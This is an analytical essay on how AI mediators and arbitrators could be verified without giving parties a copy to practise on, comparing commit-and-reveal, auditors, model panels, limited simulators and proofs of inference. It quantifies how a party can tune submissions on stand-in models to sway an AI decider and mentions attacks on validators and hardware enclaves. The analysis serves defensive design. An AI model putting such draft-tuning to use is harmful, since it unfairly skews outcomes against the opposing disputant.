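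Cofone and Strandburg treat private companies as the public's agents where the law restricts their decisions for the public's benefit, as in hiring and lending. That part of their argument is weaker for private arbitration, which rests more on consent. But a mediator or arbitrator promises to be neutral between the disputants, and both have reason to want evidence that it is.

A decider's own conduct can also show how seriously to take its fear of gaming. Cofone and Strandburg would be suspicious of a decider that tolerates many undeserved wins but cites gaming as a reason for secrecy. By the same reasoning, an operator that sells unlimited rehearsals could not convincingly cite gaming as a reason to withhold its criteria.

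### Error profiles and the burden of proof

Cofone and Strandburg start from a decider's error profile to determine how much it must disclose. For a yes-or-no decision, this is how often people get a benefit they don't deserve (false positives) and how often they miss one they do deserve (false negatives), overall and for each group. The group rates matter because a system that is wrong 10% of the time overall may be right for 97% of one group and only 65% of another. Cofone and Strandburg argue that deciders should always publish these rates, since nobody can game a system by knowing how often it errs.

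What has to follow depends on the rates:

- If errors are rare for every group, the system is probably hard to game, and a decider who claims otherwise has to explain why.
- If errors are common, gaming can't do much further damage, so the decider should usually disclose nearly everything.
- If the system is of middling quality, gaming is a real possibility, and so is the honest correction of errors. When the errors fall mainly on one group, or mostly in one direction without a good reason, a court or regulator should presume that more disclosure is due unless the decider can justify the pattern.

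The presumption in the last case is useful because it puts the burden of proof on the operator, which has the case files. But applying the scheme to an AI mediator raises several difficulties.

A low error rate is little evidence that an AI mediator resists gaming if the operator measured it on honest first drafts. Clear, well-organised statements may usually come from people with sound cases, but that may change once everyone has a language model to write them. Cofone and Strandburg recognise that an accurate proxy can depend on a link that people can break. Their example is a gang's meeting place, which identifies members perfectly until the gang learns that the police are watching it. They regard such links as rare, but these links may be common in systems that judge text. An operator would also have to measure errors on submissions written to game the system.

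In a dispute, a false positive for one party is also a false negative for the other, as when the contractor wins $6,000 that the café owner doesn't owe him. The operator should therefore report how often errors favour contractors over customers, claimants over respondents, or repeat players over newcomers.

Someone also has to decide which awards were wrong. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more intensively. Suppose experienced arbitrators decide 100 closed cases again without seeing the AI's result, and they think it was wrong in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would run from about 5% to 17%. If seven of the ten errors favoured businesses, that would be weak evidence of bias, because an even-handed system would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about a third of the time. Reliably detecting a true 70–30 split would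 take about 50 errors, which at a 10% error rate means reviewing about 500 cases. A mediator's proposal is even harder to assess, because there may be no single correct settlement.

To the objection that nobody knows the error rate, Cofone and Strandburg answer that a decider who can't estimate it for a consequential system has failed a minimum standard, and that a duty to publish an estimate would make deciders collect the data. The requirement seems fair for an operator with thousands of cases. It is harder on a newcomer like Dyspute.ai, though such a company could test its system on old disputes.

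Where no error rate exists, they would let marked differences in outcomes between groups support the presumption. Under their approach, an operator whose system favoured businesses as heavily as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the Kleros test would have to show that the complaints really were that weak. For systems that generate text, they also accept substitutes such as measures of consistent bias in one direction. Swapping the parties' names and roles would be one way to measure this without having to agree on who should have won.

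### Different disclosures for different readers

Cofone and Strandburg criticise debates limited to whether to disclose. The people whom a system judges may use information about it to game it, competitors may use the information to copy the system, and the public needs the information to hold the decider to account. Since the three groups overlap, Cofone and Strandburg would give some details to an intermediary: an independent auditor, an expert agency, or a court that forbids the parties' lawyers to pass on what they see. An operator could also start with basic facts and release more if those raise suspicions.

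For an AI mediator, this would mean publishing the criteria, the estimated error profile and the results by type of party, but showing the full prompt only to an auditor. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets by sending disputed information to an authority or a judge.

A court order of this kind won't help the café owner much, because hiring a lawyer or an expert to read the prompt could cost more than the $6,000 at stake. She would have to rely on someone who had examined the system for all its users. Cofone and Strandburg warn that intermediaries have their own interests, so it matters who pays an auditor. They suggest that a group's representatives should perhaps owe the group a legal duty of loyalty. An auditor also needs to understand both the kind of dispute and the software, and may want information the operator doesn't have. For example, an operator that rents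 its model can show an auditor its prompt but not how the model was trained.

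## How can parties verify the mediator without getting a copy to practise on?

Showing the prompt only to an auditor is one of several ways to give the café owner evidence without giving the contractor a copy of the mediator. These arrangements differ in what she can check, when she can check it and how much he can still gain by practising. The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of that gain. With 100 drafts, he gained 0.63 points by practising on a single stand-in model, which no operator can prevent, and 1.13 points by practising on an exact copy. Operators can combine most of the arrangements.

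### Commit and reveal

An operator can fix its configuration before a case and reveal it afterwards. To do this it publishes a commitment, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe as a short fingerprint that locks a larger piece of data in place. The steps are:

1. The operator writes the whole configuration into one file: model and version, system prompt, criteria, settings, document-processing code and any further steps.
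2. It generates a salt, a long random number that it has never used before.
3. It puts the salt and the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any data into a short string. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file that gives the same one.
4. It publishes the string, with a date, before either party files.
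5. It runs the case.
6. It reveals the file and the salt, and anyone can hash them again and compare.

The string is *h* = H(*s* ‖ *C*), where *C* is the file, *s* is the salt, H is the hash function and ‖ joins *s* and *C*. Hall's plan for prediction markets would put *C* itself on the public record, whereas here the public sees only *h* until the case is over.

Without the salt, if the prompt had leaked, the contractor could hash it with each of the few plausible models and the likely settings until the result matched the published string. He would then know exactly what to copy. A four-digit salt would only multiply his work by 10,000, which a computer could easily handle, but he could never search through all the possible salts of 256 random bits. The operator must also publish only one string per case, because if it published twenty, it could decide afterwards which one to open.

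After the reveal, the café owner can read the prompt, run the case with the parties swapped and test the system on past cases, but by then she has an award against her. In the United States, a party generally has three months to ask a court to set an award aside, on narrow grounds, so a reveal after that deadline would be of little use to her. In a mediation, the operator could reveal the file after the last proposal but before anyone signs. The café owner could then check the system before accepting, but the contractor could use the copy to estimate what she had told the mediator in confidence.

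The string proves that the file stayed the same, but the operator could still have run something else. An operator that rents its model can commit only to the model's name, and Xia and colleagues warn that a provider may quietly serve a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises.

Each reveal gives repeat players a practice copy. If the operator uses the same configuration for the contractor's next invoice, the contractor gains the full 1.13 points. If the operator rewrites the prompt but keeps the model, the correlation between the contractor's copy and the new mediator might be 0.7, for a gain of 0.88. The café owner has no later case where she can use what she learns. Changing the configuration for every case would bring back the problems of replacing it after every leak.

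One compromise would be to use each configuration for three months, then retire and publish it. A newcomer would learn as much from the published configuration as a company with a hundred cases. But successive configurations would resemble each other, especially in how they screen out manipulative text. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that draft consensus statements for groups, argues that once such screening methods are public, attackers inevitably study them and write text that evades them.

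The operator doesn't have to reveal everything. Xia and colleagues explain that the maker of a commitment can reveal chosen parts of the data and prove that they match the fingerprint. The operator could reveal the model and the criteria to everyone and show the screening methods only to an auditor. The computing costs almost nothing, and the main expense is developing and testing replacements for the configurations that the operator retires.

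### An auditor or a joint expert

A standing auditor examines the system for everyone who uses it. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, receives the full configuration and a way to run it, and tests it as the café owner would test a copy if she had the time and skill. The auditor then publishes its findings but not the prompt. A joint expert does the same work for a single case, much as an arbitrator might appoint an engineer to find out why the tiles cracked, and the parties share the cost.

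An audit describes the system as it was on a particular day, so the owner needs a commitment that connects it to her own case. If the operator publishes one fingerprint per release and the auditor names the fingerprint of the release it examined, she only has to check that her case carries the same one. An auditor with access to the server logs could also check a sample of cases to see which model and prompt the operator actually used.

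An auditor could measure how much a party gains by tuning its statement to the mediator, which no party can measure alone. The auditor could take 50 closed files, have testers use a public model to write 100 versions of one side's statement, and report how far the best version moved the award. Knowing that a tuned draft gains, say, 4% of the claim would help the owner decide whether to accept the process but would give the contractor little he could use.

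The contractor keeps his stand-in model and its 0.63 points. He gets more only if someone leaks the configuration, and each employee of the auditor is one more person who could leak it. For the same reason, an audit firm that also advises companies on their disputes would be a poor choice.

Which version is practical depends on cost. If an expert charges $300 an hour and needs two days, the fee is $4,800, in a dispute over $6,000. If a standing audit costs $50,000 a year, an operator with 5,000 annual cases spends $10 on each, while one with 100 spends $500, more than the $299 that Adri charges for a mediation. Small operators might have to share an auditor or rely on the provider organisations that license their software.

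### Published criteria and an error profile

The operator could instead keep the prompt secret and publish the standards the prompt is meant to apply, along with the system's error rates by type of party. The café owner would then know before filing, for example, that anyone claiming payment for extra work must show that the customer approved it.

A disputant can verify very little on her own. If the outcome comes with reasons, she can check whether they follow the disclosed criteria. She can't tell whether the prompt contains other instructions, or whether the operator measured the mediator's errors honestly, unless an auditor confirms both.

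The contractor can paste the criteria into the instructions for his stand-in model, which would make it a better stand-in. If that raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6, his gain from 100 drafts would rise from 0.63 to 0.75 points. Some of the gain might come from better evidence, since he would know to look for a signed approval. The models of partial disclosure are of little help here, because they assume people can't practise on a close imitation.

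Writing the criteria down is cheap, and most of the cost lies in measuring the errors.

### A panel drawn by lot after filing

An operator could publish several tested configurations, let the parties study and run all of them, and pick one at random after the filing deadline. The café owner could carry out her first three checks on every configuration before agreeing to take part. She could also check the draw if the operator announces in advance that it will use, for example, the numbers from a public lottery held after the deadline.

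Suppose the pool has nine configurations, each on a different model, and the operator draws three and averages their scores. The contractor tests 100 drafts on one of the models, A, and submits the one with the highest score. As before, *σ* is 0.5 and two runs of the same model have a correlation of 0.9. If the other models' scores are uncorrelated with A's, his draft has an advantage only on A. A has a one-in-three chance of being drawn and would supply a third of the score, so he gains 0.38 points if A is drawn and 0.13 on average.

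If the other models' scores partly agree with A's, the draft also scores well with them. The table shows his gain for different correlations between two models' scores of his drafts.

| Correlation between models | Model A not on the panel | Model A on the panel | Average over the draw | Draft tuned on all nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
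| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The last column accounts for the nine practice copies the operator has in effect published. A careful party would score each draft on all nine and file the one with the best average. At a correlation of 0.5, that would gain him 0.92 points, most of what he would get from an exact copy of a single mediator. He could use the same method against a secret mediator. Nine public models that each had a correlation of 0.5 with the mediator and with one another would gain him 0.84 points.

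The number of models on the panel does not affect the averages in the two right-hand columns, though drawing one model instead of three would make each case depend more on luck. The protection comes from differences in how the models in the pool judge.

#### How alike are the models?

Nobody seems to have measured how well a draft tuned on one mediator carries over to a panel of others. The nearest evidence is about whether models make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled. For each pair, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

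The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that a panel of *k* models is worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation. Nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and by the same formula three would be worth 1.7. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. An operator therefore can't build a varied pool by writing nine prompts for the same few models.

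Newer and better models may be even more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small downloadable ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones therefore raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone.

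Choosing models from different companies can reduce shared errors, but not consistently. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping and found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and that accurate models were more alike. But in Kohli's test the difference between families was small, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. An operator would need to measure the correlations on the kind of case it handles.

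Models that make the same mistakes about sentence logic may not share a weakness for a particular heading, so a draft tuned on one model could work on others better or worse than these figures suggest. Mixing models does seem to help against crude manipulation, as the committee of seven did in the earlier attack studies.

The operator pays for an error profile for each of the nine configurations and for three runs per case. An award could also depend partly on luck, since customers with identical files might be assigned different panels and get different results.

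#### GenLayer's validators

GenLayer, a blockchain company, is building a network that settles disputes and other questions of judgment in roughly this way. Independent operators called validators each run a language model of their choice. According to GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe*, the network starts by picking five validators at random for each decision, and at least three must agree. Anyone who objects can post a bond to have a larger group decide again, up to a maximum of 1,000 validators.

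Each validator is also supposed to filter what the parties write before its model reads it, which GenLayer calls greyboxing. The filter may paraphrase the text, break it up differently or flag statistically odd passages. Validators should set their filters differently, so that a phrase that gets past one is likely to fail at another. GenLayer's *Universal Attacks* proposes the random selection and the filters as defences against text that works on many models at once. Paraphrasing could help against the contractor's hundredth draft, since it may remove an advantage that depends on exact wording. It could also obscure the exact wording of a text message that the whole dispute depends on.

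The protection depends on how often a tuned draft persuades a single validator. If validators judge independently, a draft that persuades each one 30% of the time will win over at least three of five only 16% of the time. At 60%, it will win over at least three of five 68% of the time, and an appeal to a larger group will make its success more likely. GenLayer presents appeals as lowering the attacker's chances, which is true only for drafts that fail with most validators. If the validators all react alike, the size of the group hardly matters.

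In January 2026, GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury* acknowledged that researchers had found attacks that worked on all models, and that the effect of similarity between models had yet to be measured on its trial network. It also described two features that could weaken the defence. First, GenLayer planned to reward validators who vote with the majority and penalise the others, which gives each validator a reason to choose the model most others use. The company was considering extra rewards for rarely used models to counter this. Second, anyone considering an appeal can see the validators' full history, from which a repeat player could learn each one's preferences.

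GenLayer's guide *Prompt Injection* advises developers to minimise free text from users and add human review for critical decisions. A mediator can't follow the advice on free text because it has to judge the parties' accounts. GenLayer also estimated that it would have to pay validators 60 to 100 times the cost of running a model to stop them from copying the first answer. All these claims are the company's own, and it gives no test results for the filters or the random selection. There appears to be no outside test.

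### A simulator with a limited number of runs

The operator could offer both sides the same official simulator and limit how often each may use it. The AAA's Resolution Simulator is one example, though it has no published limit. The table shows how a limit would change the contractor's gain, using the same illustrative numbers. In the last column, he first writes 100 drafts, scores them on his stand-in model, and tests only the best ones on the simulator.

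| Simulator runs allowed | He uses only the simulator | He screens 100 drafts on a stand-in first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.38 | about 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.52 | about 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.69 | about 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

A limit of five runs removes more than half of the gain for a party who relies on the simulator, but only about a sixth for a party who prepares first. The last column assumes the stand-in predicts the simulator as well as it predicts the mediator.

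The limit does more to narrow the gap between the parties. If the café owner uses only her five runs, she gains 0.52 points and he gains 0.95, a gap of 0.43. Without any simulator, she would probably file her first draft and face a gap of 0.63. With unlimited runs, she might still try only five drafts while he tried 100, and the gap would be 0.61. But if she never opens the simulator, she ends up 0.95 points behind even with the limit, which is worse than having no simulator at all.

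He could also get round the limit by entering the same facts under invented names or by spreading his experiments over several invoices. The operator could tie the runs to a filed case, compare new files with old ones, and tell each side how many runs the other has used. It could also return a rough range instead of a decision with reasons. He would learn less from each run, but the owner might not learn that she should have attached the photographs.

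Five runs are far too few for the swap check, but the operator could run a fixed test on request. It would exchange the parties' names or reverse the order of their statements, run the original and the changed version 100 times each, and report only the difference between the averages. The owner would learn whether names or order affect her case. The contractor couldn't use the test to compare two headings, because he wouldn't choose what changed. At an assumed 50 cents per run, the test would cost $100, a third of Adri's fee.

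### Proof that the promised model ran

Under any of these arrangements, the café owner has to trust an auditor who has checked that the system in the operator's file is the one that handled her case. Two kinds of technology could show this to her while keeping the configuration secret.

#### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory can't be read by whoever runs the machine. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and someone elsewhere can trace the signature back to the manufacturer before trusting the machine (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The operator would load the committed configuration into the protected area, and the owner or her adviser would compare the signed measurement with the published fingerprint. The operator would have to load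 the prompt at launch too, because the measurement would not cover a prompt fetched later.

Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips keep the model and the text encrypted in the chips' memory and on the links between chips. The older H100 encrypted neither its memory nor those links, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The paper traces most of the slowdown to encrypted transfers between the main processor and the AI chip and to a delay each time the chip starts a task. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier test in which unprotected machines switched between models faster and handled more requests. A mediator that has days to answer can tolerate the slower speed.

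Hardware protection is vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the computer. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech put a device between a computer's processor and its memory and captured secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas. With those keys, an attacker can also defeat Nvidia's protection and run AI models outside it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that a similar attack on older Intel chips took under 45 minutes with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The researchers behind that attack advised against letting just anyone join a network as a trusted machine.

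The machine's owner is best placed to carry out such an attack, so an operator that vouches for a server in its own office proves little to a suspicious party. It would do better to rent the hardware from a large cloud company with no stake in the dispute. The same problem affects GenLayer, which plans to run some validators' models in AMD's protected area and store the signed evidence with each decision (GenLayer, 2025).

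#### Mathematical proof

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip maker. The operator translates the model's calculation into equations and attaches a short proof that the committed model produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof within seconds without learning the model or the prompt.

Producing the proof is slow. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single pass over 2,048 tokens (word fragments) took about 13 minutes on one data-centre chip, for a model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers set by training). A model makes one pass for every token it writes, so proving each pass separately would take more than two weeks for a 2,000-token draft award. Newer systems prove a whole generated text at once, at roughly 90 to 200 tokens a minute, but those speeds were for models with at most 270 million parameters, which are far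 too small to weigh a dispute. These systems also convert the model's numbers to a simpler format first, so the operator would have to measure the error profile of the converted model.

The company Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which would be fast enough. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an analysis by the IT company noze, notes that in August outsiders could not rerun the benchmarks and Attestable had not declared which proof system it used.

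Lighter methods check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to every intermediate value, then reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing took 6 milliseconds and checking took 12, for a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. An earlier full proof for a model with seven billion parameters took 388 seconds. Revealing one path is closer to a spot check than to a proof of the whole run, and each check exposes a small part of the model.

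Another approach is to prove a result only when someone challenges it. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes systems in which results become final after about seven days and challengers lose a deposit if their challenge is frivolous. It describes this wait as too long for most applications, but parties who have already waited weeks for an award could wait another week.

The simplest check is to run the case again. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, Gensyn's software gives identical results on any supported hardware and issues a receipt that lets anyone repeat a decision. But repeating it requires the model, the prompt and the case file, so a party who can check the decision can also practise on the system. A mediator's operator would therefore have to limit reruns to an auditor.

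None of these methods helps an operator that rents a model unless the provider takes part, because only the provider can load the model into protected hardware or prove its calculations. That may be a serious obstacle for the AAA, if it uses OpenAI's models. A proof also would not cover the human arbitrator's later changes, and the contractor's gain would still be 0.63 points.

### The arrangements compared

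The last column gives the contractor's gain from 100 drafts, under the same illustrative assumptions as before. The panel's figure assumes a correlation of 0.5 between models.

| Arrangement | Read the prompt | Swap the parties | Measure the lean over past cases | Confirm which system ran | Remaining rehearsal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit and reveal | After the case | After the case | After the case, with past files | Only that the promised file stayed the same | 0.63 at first, up to 1.13 if the operator reuses the configuration |
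| Auditor or joint expert | The auditor can | The auditor can | The auditor can | The auditor can, from the logs | 0.63 |
| Published criteria and error profile | No | No | Only the operator's own figures | No | About 0.75 |
| Panel drawn from a published pool | Before filing | Before filing | Before filing, with past files | The draw, but not the run | 0.68 if tuned on one model, 0.92 if tuned on all nine |
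| Simulator limited to five runs | No | Only if the operator runs a fixed test | No | No | 0.52, or about 0.95 with a stand-in as well |
| Proof that the committed model ran | No | No | No | Yes, for the AI's part | 0.63 |
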